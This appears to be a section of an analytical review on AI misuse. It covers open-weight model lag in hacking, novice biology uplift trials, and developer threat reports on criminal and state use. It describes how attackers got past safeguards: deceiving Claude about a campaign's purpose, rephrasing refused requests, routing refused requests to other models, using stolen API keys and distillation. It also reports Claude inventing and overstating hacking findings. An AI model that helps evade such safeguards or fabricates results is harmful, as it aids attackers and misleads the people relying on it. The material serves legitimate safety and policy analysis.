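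### What a delay of months is worth

If an attacker can get what he needs from Kimi K3, a refusal from Claude makes little difference to him. For such tasks, the safeguards of hosted models may even hinder honest users more than attackers. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards of Anthropic's models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack, so it used open-weight models instead. That month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need models as capable as those attackers have.

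An attacker who needs the best models but can't break their safeguards has to wait for an open-weight model to catch up. AISI describes this interval as preparation time, in which organisations with access to the strongest closed models can find and repair their own weaknesses. Suppose open models acquire a new hacking skill seven months after closed ones. A hospital that starts preparing immediately and needs three months is never exposed to attackers who rely on open models. One that needs twelve months is exposed for five months instead of twelve. A hospital that does nothing until open models catch up gains nothing from the delay. Schneier argues that a delay helps society as a whole only if people use the time, and he doubts that they will.

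Preparing for attacks can help the attacker when a security fix is public but hasn't yet reached users, because the fix can reveal the flaw. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies in The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's view fits software that updates itself within hours, while Papadatos's fits a scanner that a hospital updates once a year.

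The Firefox result also shows how quickly reassurance about open models can go out of date. In August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whose company sells competing hosted models, warned that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would greatly accelerate the threat. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that such alarm may be exaggerated, because in the joint evaluation Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice through any of 41 known flaws in Chrome's engine. The leading American models succeeded with 20 of them on average. In those tests too, the model received the fix along with the flawed program. GLM-5.3's success was on another browser with a different set-up, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they are only about three months apart.

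The cost of hardware gives limited protection because attackers can rent it, as CAISI did when it ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at its network attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Those estimates use the developers' advertised prices. An attacker who wants privacy would have to pay more, but hardly enough to stop a criminal group. Someone who will only use a home computer has to wait longer for a comparable model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card reach the level of the best models within a year.

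Safeguards on hosted models may also make open models less capable of hacking. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation, and the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at general work. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so answers copied from Claude would contain few examples of advanced hacking. This explanation is a guess that depends on the accusation being true, and a developer can also train a model directly on hacking exercises, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But if it is right, a hosted model's safeguards offer some protection even against people who never use that model.

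The lag between hosted and open-weight models helps more in computer security than against mass-casualty weapons. Network defenders keep improving, so they benefit if attackers are always some months behind. But if an open-weight model ever gives a novice enough help to make a pathogen, that help stays available permanently, however much hosted models improve. Until then, the lag is useful only for preparing measures that work whatever model the attacker has, such as stockpiling vaccines or checking who orders dangerous DNA.

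## Trials of whether models help novices with dangerous biology

Benchmarks measure how well a model answers questions, but not what a person can achieve with the answers, so researchers run uplift trials to learn how close existing models come to helping a novice make a pathogen. They randomly assign volunteers to two groups and give everyone the same tasks. One group can use language models and the internet, while the other can use only the internet. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in talent and experience, so if one does much better, the models are the likely reason. Asking volunteers to make a weapon would be irresponsible, so researchers choose harmless tasks that require similar skills.

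In 2024, OpenAI and the think tank RAND each published a study in which participants planned or looked up information but did no laboratory work. Neither study could show whether someone could carry out such a plan in practice.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial to test this. They recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. In the summer of 2025 they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Seventy-seven could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while the other 76 had only the internet.

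The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive over several generations, to assemble pieces of DNA into small rings (molecular cloning), and to produce a virus in human cells. Together they model the main steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself, and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried the product of one into the next. Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

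| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids with a pipette (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Four people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five without. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. The strongest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where the group with models succeeded about six days earlier. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without, and this difference was statistically significant.

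The main result is weak evidence that models made no difference, because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead.

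Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that language models multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a novice had a 20% chance without a language model, the central estimate would raise it to 28%, with an interval from 15% to 52%. The data are therefore compatible with language models somewhat reducing novices' success, having no effect, or more than doubling it. They put the probability of at least some benefit at about 86%. They chose this analysis after the trial had produced so few successes, which is a reason to trust it less than a test fixed in advance.

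The upper end of the interval is the most useful for judging risk, because it suggests that a very large effect is unlikely for an average novice using mid-2025 models. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a later trial found a fivefold uplift. The upper end of the interval is about half that uplift. But an average may not reflect a few unusually able people, who are the most likely to succeed at making a weapon.

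### What held the participants back

The trial barely tested safeguards, and refusals probably don't explain why the models were of limited use. The models ran without safety classifiers, and the tasks were harmless, so the models' own training was unlikely to make them refuse. Hong and colleagues don't discuss trained refusals, and they attribute the models' limited usefulness to wrong answers, novices who didn't know what to ask, and the demands of laboratory work.

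Wrong answers hurt participants most in molecular cloning, where the models often supplied incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models requested materials sooner than those without, but they did not request the correct ones any sooner. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times, in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

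Such errors may have hindered participants more than the original analysis suggested. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and from RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, concentrates on a step that needs no manual skill, choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the group with models had requested the correct pieces. Only 12 of them finished the task, which made inexperience at the bench look like the main obstacle.

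However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces, some right and some wrong. Of the 60 who requested anything, 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only the remaining 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did.

If better models had given all 60 the right pieces and method, and 41% had then succeeded at the bench, about 25 people would have finished. That is 32% of the group, compared with 18% of those who had only the internet. The true figure would probably be lower, because the people who chose correctly were presumably more capable than the rest. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. They report on the models' advice, and we don't yet know what novices would achieve with it.

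It is harder to tell how much poor questioning mattered. Some participants hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of unhealthy cells might have helped a model diagnose the problem. Yet in cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check, people who used the models more did no better. Both groups said YouTube was more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what good technique looks like. Over the eight weeks, people who had the models came to think they helped less, while people who didn't have them grew more convinced that they would have helped.

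### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology that needs only a computer and found a much larger effect. The study used eight sets of biosecurity questions and problems, some with a time limit of up to 13 hours. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternately with and without models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one coding task each, either with models or without. The models were again from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for a few participants, Claude Opus 4.

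Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy was about three and a half times as high. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without them, while experts scored 22%. The comparison with experts favors the novices, because they had ample time and the experts had at most half an hour per question.

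Novices left much of the models' ability unused. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with access to models scored 25%. Novices with models were also overconfident. When they said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time.

For one long virology problem, Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the published paper on which it was based. Participants without models scored 58% and those with models scored 53%, so the advantage that models gave on other tasks disappeared. This suggests that part of that advantage came from finding the right source, though the result is less reliable than the others because instructions were missing and the models sometimes refused to help.

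The results of the two trials are more compatible than they look. An accuracy of 17% is a large improvement on 5%, but most of the answers are still wrong, and a laboratory project needs many things to go right. If a project depended on three such independent answers, a novice's chance of getting all three right would rise roughly 40-fold, from about 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 200, but the novice would still almost certainly fail.

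### Getting help and using it

Zhang and colleagues left the models' safeguards on and report that 89.6% of the participants with models gave "no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards". They conclude that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use in realistic situations. The percentage comes from software that searched the participants' written comments for signs of difficulty. A participant who got around a refusal without mentioning it would count as having had no difficulty, and so would one whose questions were never refused.

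The questions came from benchmarks on dual-use biology, which can serve medicine as well as weapons, and participants could ask them without stating any intent to cause harm. As Narayanan and Kapoor argued, a model can't refuse all such questions without also failing honest users. The result is good evidence that a novice could get expert-level help on such questions in 2025, but much weaker evidence about requests that are dangerous in themselves, which developers' classifiers are supposed to stop. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic had just introduced such classifiers, and developers have added more safeguards since.

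A would-be attacker can thus struggle to get a model's help or to use it. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues removed most of the difficulty of getting help, but the difficulty of using it was enough to keep 95% of participants with models from finishing. In the computer trial, most people had little trouble getting help, but they lost perhaps half of what the models could offer because they struggled to use it. On live services, where developers block some biological requests, an attacker may face both difficulties, and a jailbreak can make the answers somewhat worse.

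Better safeguards make it harder to get help from a model, but the help becomes easier to use as models make fewer mistakes and understand clumsy questions. Attackers benefit from these improvements without doing anything. Much of the novices' trouble in the laboratory came from model faults that developers have strong commercial reasons to fix.

Zhang and colleagues observe that misleading answers often obstruct people more than refusals do, because a determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere, while one who gets a plausible wrong answer confidently pursues it. The laboratory participants were misled in this way by accident. A developer who misled users deliberately would have to be very sure of their intentions, because an honest scientist mistaken for a malicious user would receive wrong answers rather than merely an annoying refusal.

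### Whether laboratory skill is a lasting barrier

Better answers may not be enough if the work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing something and can't fully put into words. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that finding instructions isn't the hard part of making a bioweapon, since researchers have published protocols for most of the techniques. Even moving liquid with a pipette depends on the angle of the tip, the speed of the hand and the thickness of the liquid, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts. Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn from someone who already does it.

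But *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills. The three draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, and they warn biosecurity professionals not to rely too heavily on novices' inexperience.

The laboratory trial gives some support to both. More than three-quarters of the novices learned to pipette accurately with no human teacher. Those who succeeded typically needed eight attempts if they had only the internet and five if they also had models. More than half of the internet-only group managed cell culture, although Hong and colleagues had expected it to be difficult because it relies on sterile technique and a trained eye. But 94% of participants failed to complete the core sequence, even though somebody else had set up the laboratory, bought the materials and split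 the work into separate tasks. Lack of skill seems to be a weak barrier to any single basic step but a much stronger one to a whole project, at least within eight weeks, and a patient attacker would have longer than that.

Machines can also do some of the manual laboratory work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of computer-based biology tasks for agents, includes a real experiment in which a laboratory robot assembled DNA using instructions written by an OpenAI model. The leading models match or exceed human experts on the benchmark. But a project involves much more than one robotic procedure, and somebody still has to supply the robot and work out why experiments fail. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks to test how well agents interpret ambiguous images and conflicting results from routine laboratory work. OpenAI reports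 that GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol, though models still fall short in some areas.

### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic ran its own trials with novices before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, these showed notable uplift on acquiring bioweapons and contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and Google also increased their precautions that year, because the companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. Showing that the models would help requires much stronger evidence than being unable to rule it out, and the laboratory trial soon afterward found less uplift than most forecasters expected.

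Some developers still report little risk from novices. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the company Reflection compared its new model with the open-weight Kimi K3 by having novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, without any laboratory work. Reflection graded the plans on 14 points and concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, but acknowledged that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier. These limitations are good reasons to withhold judgement rather than conclude that there is no uplift.

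In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although it judged that the model hadn't crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Well-resourced actors can hire trained biologists, who can spot many wrong answers and already have the manual skills. The obstacles that stopped the novices would therefore hinder these actors least, leaving safeguards and the difficulty of the science itself as the remaining barriers.

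*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests a similar pattern among users with basic university-level biology, who may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this in cell culture, but all their participants were near-beginners. In an essay published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's co-authors warns that trials with teams of experts will be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define.

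As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using that year's models. Reflection says its own trials are at an early stage. The delay isn't surprising, since the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, independently of any one company's release schedule, and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. It accepts that some models would be released before a trial had shown how much they help. It thinks this may be tolerable if the risk of misuse is low and the developer can tighten the safeguards afterwards. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that once the weights are public.

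## What recorded attacks show about the use of models by criminals and states

The novices in the laboratory trial often couldn't tell when a model was wrong, but many people who misuse models outside the laboratory can, or they want help with something much easier than growing a virus. Most public information about this misuse comes from AI developers, who monitor their own services, investigate suspicious accounts and publish the cases they find most notable. The best-documented cases show how the attackers got help, where the model failed and, less often, how much harm the attackers did.

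### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

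The operators got Claude's help by deceiving it about the purpose of the work. Several copies of the model then mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

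That percentage measures labour, but the few minutes someone spends deciding whether to attack a ministry may matter more than the hours of scanning beforehand. The operators had also built the software that coordinated the copies of Claude. Most of the hacking tools that software used were free and publicly available.

The model frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. Its output included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check all its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much time they lost. Each error probably cost them little time, because they could test a password in seconds, whereas a novice who picks the wrong piece of DNA may not find out for days. Weaknesses that the model missed would have been a bigger problem,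 because the attackers would have had no result to check.

We don't know why most of the targets escaped. They may have had good defences, the model may have failed, or Anthropic, which banned the accounts as it identified them over ten days, may have acted in time. A spy can tolerate many failures, since each attempt takes little effort with an agent and a few successes may be enough.

Anthropic reports that the attackers stole data from some of the networks and probably handed their access to other teams for continued spying, but it doesn't name the victims or quantify the damage. A well-resourced state group could presumably have broken into some of these networks without Claude, so the model's main contribution was labour. Claude's refusals did little to prevent the attacks, and account monitoring ended the campaign on Anthropic's service.

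### Attackers who automate the checking

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases include hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, biology and conventional weapons. Hackers with fewer people and less money than GTG-1002 now worked in a similar way.

One French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and got inside at least 14. The activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from one campaign-management platform, then used Claude to build a search engine over stolen data so that anyone could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted movement. The activist broke into at least a third of the targets, which seems to be a higher share than GTG-1002 managed, but political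 parties and small media outlets are probably easier to break into than technology companies.

Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from a stolen access token to full control of one company's cloud systems in about three hours. They took more than a terabyte of data from another company, including millions of payment card records. A Russian espionage group had AI agents monitor whether security products detected its malware and rebuild the malware until it was no longer detected. The group stole email from at least eight organisations.

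Several of these groups dealt with unreliable models by automatically checking their output. Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, had agents test each exploit on their own copy of the target product and revise it until it worked. Their search for flaws in network equipment found more than a dozen possible new ones in a month. A Russian-speaking criminal had software retest his agents' findings before adding them to a report, and the French-speaking activist had agents vet findings from different AI models. With these checks, an invented result wastes computing time rather than an expert's time. Automated checking works where a computer can recognise success, such as when an exploit breaks into a system.

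Anthropic claims that a year earlier such campaigns would have required many skilled operators and specialist knowledge. It defines uplift as the extra speed, scale and depth that an attacker gains from AI, but nobody observed the same attackers working without AI. The claim is an informed judgement, which is plausible for the lone activist but much weaker evidence than a randomised trial like those biologists ran. Anthropic also acknowledges that the attacks used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software, and that people still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the results.

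### Virologists, filters and older models

In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project involved altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, in ways that would affect how well it spreads and evades the immune system. Such work can help with vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the research at a military institute.

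The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the application. Anthropic investigated anyway and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model instead. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its write-ups. Claude had also written much of the code that diverted sensitive requests to other models. The developer had described that code to Claude as a fix for excessive refusals.

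In a test of safeguards, the blocked application would count as a success. Whether it protected anyone depends on how much the competitor's model could do. (Anthropic withholds the names of the countries and institutions, and doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.)

Another researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Because the classifiers on stronger models block such work, the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical and far less than a stronger model could have given. The company is assessing its own safeguards, but its estimate is consistent with the results of Zhu and colleagues, in which Haiku 4.5 ranked last among the Claude models tested.

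Anthropic says its tests showed that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, were far from being able to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research. It can no longer give this assurance about its current models. Anthropic did put stricter safeguards on Opus 4 in 2025, but those were meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. For skilled biologists, then, the limit in 2025 was mainly what the models could do, and since then preventing misuse has depended more on safeguards.

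Anthropic's filters don't cover everything a skilled biologist might want. One customer of an illicit reseller had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on how pox viruses disable immune defences, in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the proposal was explicitly about weakening the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two other researchers redesigned toxins and venoms with little interference, because Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons. The company concludes that filters can't reliably identify intent in such work, and that it can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to verified users.

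None of the published cases of misuse involved Claude Fable or the even more restricted Mythos models, except one case of distillation. This could mean that their stronger safeguards worked, or that attackers hardly had the opportunity to misuse them. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5 only in June 2026, so attackers had less than three months to use that model before the reporting period ended, and the general public has no access to Mythos 5. Newer misuse may also be harder to detect.

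### What people got after a refusal

Anthropic's cases are unusually informative about what happens after a refusal.

| Actor | What the safeguards stopped | What the actor got anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya researchers | Help with the grant application | Editing of research write-ups; access to a competitor's model |
| Bird flu researcher | Help from stronger models | Weeks of help from two weak models |
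| Weapons developers in Yemen | Many requests, but not all | Guidance software for a rocket, which appears to have failed in a test |
| Iranian malware developer | Nine in ten openly malicious requests | Spyware and phishing pages, through less obvious requests |
| User linked to a Chinese police academy | A first request for a report on potential unrest | Guidance naming ten private citizens to target for "control" |
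| Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic | A request to name real people as militants | Daily pro-Russian material for radio; accusations attributed to anonymous sources |
| Chinese dating-app company | Almost nothing | Over 4,700 fake personas that chatted with at least 25,000 people in two weeks |

Refusals were most effective against direct requests, and they sometimes reduced the harm. Claude's refusal to name someone as a militant for the propagandist probably left that person better off. But none of these actors appears to have given up because of a refusal. They rephrased the request, accepted less than they had asked for or looked for help elsewhere.

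The dating apps are an extreme case because Claude had so little reason to refuse. It sent about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, and each looked like ordinary role-play. The fraud lay in telling users they were talking to people. Claude couldn't make live video calls, so the company hired people for that, roughly one for every three AI personas. This limit raised the company's costs but didn't stop the fraud.

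Bans have a similar weakness if the user no longer needs the model. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a platform on which the country's intelligence service can monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform runs on local models and still works without Claude. To prevent this, a safeguard would have had to stop the programming itself, most of which presumably resembled ordinary software development.

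### What OpenAI and Google report

Other developers report similar findings. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) states that the company had disrupted over 40 networks since February 2024. It concludes that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster and don't gain new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. In one case, OpenAI banned accounts linked to Russian-speaking criminals who were using ChatGPT to develop and refine malware.

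Google's view changed over the following year. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described gains in productivity. By May, the group was describing attackers using AI on an industrial scale. Google also identified, for the first time, an attacker with a zero-day exploit (one that uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about) that it believes AI produced. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google says its discovery may have prevented this.

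Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) summarises the September edition of Google's threat report. In one case, a criminal used a coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and keys in under six hours. But Google wrote that it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. Ten weeks later, Google Threat Intelligence Group published another edition, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Google reported in it a system that analysed and exploited flaws with no human involved, and linked the system to activity against French websites.

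That is a rapid change, though part of it may depend on definitions. An attack can run unsupervised for days and still depend on a person to choose the target and sell the stolen data. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, also says attackers still mostly exploit known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale.

OpenAI's later reports focus more on deception. In February 2026 it described a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused. Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the user still had it polish status reports about the campaign, so the campaign seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT's help in planning. The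 wider operation involved hundreds of employees, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese open-weight models running locally, so it could do without any single model.

Fraudsters have used ChatGPT for similarly routine work. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes a romance scam aimed at men in Indonesia, in which the model wrote advertisements and translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian workers. The network dealt with hundreds of targets at a time. It claimed to earn thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify those earnings.

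The success of an influence operation seems to depend more on distribution than on the model. Most of the propaganda in Anthropic's cases drew little or no genuine engagement, and state radio and television reached the widest audiences. In October 2026, OpenAI described a Russian operation that had set up a fake research institute in Latin America and hired local people who apparently believed it was real. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operation probably led politicians in several countries to comment publicly, and that OpenAI gave it the second-highest rating on an impact scale, the first case it had placed at that level. ChatGPT helped with the writing, but the local employees supplied the interviews and much of the credibility.

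### Stolen access and criminal chatbots

Google names the cost of premium models and computing power as one of the main barriers for attackers who want to make serious use of AI. It does not single out refusals in the same way, although bans add to the cost because attackers have to keep replacing their accounts.

Many attackers avoid the expense by stealing access. Companies that build software on a hosted model identify themselves with a key, a string of characters that the provider uses to bill their account. If a company leaves its key in public code, someone else can use the model at its expense and under its name. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen keys, and the ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks. Stolen keys also weaken account monitoring, because the attacker's requests appear to come from a legitimate customer.

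Access to the strongest models was harder to steal. The Russian-speaking criminal whose software retested his agents' findings attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. Anthropic says he was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed after trying more than a dozen methods. This is one of the clearest recorded cases of an attacker failing to get a better model, but he continued to attack other targets with the models he had.

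Criminals can also buy chatbots advertised as "uncensored". These may be open-weight models with their refusals removed, or ordinary hosted models accessed through stolen keys and given hidden instructions. Buyers can't reliably tell from the label which one they are getting. Russian and Ukrainian speakers sold what they said was cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. The illicit trade that Anthropic and Google describe is largely in access to mainstream models. Attackers would have less reason to go to such trouble for keys to Claude if specialised criminal models were much better for crime. Since people can download uncensored versions of many open models for free, a paid criminal chatbot may offer little beyond convenience.

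Anthropic says Chinese AI companies use similar networks of false accounts to collect training data, and it attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. Anthropic's experiments suggest that a model trained on such data can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if the exchanges hardly touch on those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. If so, blocking hacking requests on a hosted model does less to keep hacking abilities out of models trained on its answers than Kimi K3's weak hacking results seemed to suggest. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because the companies it accuses are competitors, but outside researchers could test it.

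### What threat reports leave out

A developer sees only what happens on its own service. Anthropic knew what GTG-1002 asked Claude to do, but not what the group did with other models, and it cannot track most propaganda once someone publishes it. Customers with special privacy terms can use Claude without Anthropic keeping their conversations, as the chikungunya platform did. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model running on a private computer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages.

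The people who get caught are also unlikely to be typical. Suppose 80 careless groups and 20 careful ones misuse a hosted model, and the developer catches half of the careless groups but only one in ten of the careful ones. It will catch 40 careless groups and two careful ones, so careful groups will make up about 5% of those caught, even though they are 20% of those misusing the model. If another 50 groups use only open-weight models, they won't appear in the developer's count.

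Larger samples don't remove this problem. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them had used AI for offensive tooling such as malware. But Anthropic found the accounts through its automated safeguards and investigations. If these methods are better at detecting malware than, say, requests to summarise stolen documents, the figure partly reflects what they detect best. It also can't show what share of all hackers use AI.

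Attacks that developers miss make misuse look rarer than it is, while publishing only the most striking cases makes attackers look more capable than they are. A developer may want to show that it is vigilant, that its models are powerful, or that its newest safeguards work. Attackers exaggerate too. The operators of the Russian research institute asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for even if they had played no part in them, and OpenAI couldn't corroborate everything in the operators' internal reports.

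Posts on criminal forums offer a partial check on threat reports, since they come from people whom developers may never have noticed. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre collects such posts for researchers. Forum users may complain that a model refused a request, that its code didn't run or that a paid chatbot was a fraud, and threat reports tend to miss these failures. Forums are also biased, because they contain sellers' advertisements and beginners' questions but no posts from state intelligence services.

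### Evidence that difficulty deterred an attack

An attack that never happened usually leaves no record. The absence of AI-assisted biological attacks, for instance, is very weak evidence that safeguards or unreliable models prevented them, because biological attacks were rare before language models existed. Suppose the chance of seeing no such attack in a given year is 95% if the difficulty of manipulating models deters people and 90% if it doesn't. A year without one would multiply the odds in favour of deterrence by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06.

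A record of someone who tried, failed and stopped would be much more persuasive. Investigators would need to know that he intended to cause harm and had the other means, that he stopped because of the model's refusals or mistakes, and that he didn't get the same help elsewhere. Messages that police seize from a disbanded group could establish all of this. Among the published cases, the bird flu researcher's case comes closest, since the classifiers apparently kept the dangerous work on weaker models. But the research continued, and Anthropic couldn't see whether the researcher also used a competitor's model.

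Developers could also test for deterrence by counting attempts at misuse. If a developer strengthens its safeguards against one harm, attempts at that harm on its service should fall relative to attempts at harms whose safeguards did not change. If attempts rise on other services at the same time, the attackers have moved rather than stopped. Detecting such a shift would require several developers to pool their records and count attempts in the same way, and they would still miss attempts made with open-weight models.

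The prices criminals pay for model access might reveal some of what developers can't see. If refusals and bans seriously hinder criminals, they should pay noticeably more for access that avoids both than for ordinary access, and the difference should grow as safeguards improve. A low price would suggest either that the barriers are easy to get around or that free open-weight models are good enough.

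It would be harder still to show that a model's unreliability had deterred anyone, as it did Yum's imagined organisation. GTG-1002 knew from its own results that Claude invented things, but it carried on and checked as it went. A group that read about those errors and decided not to try would not appear in Anthropic's logs.

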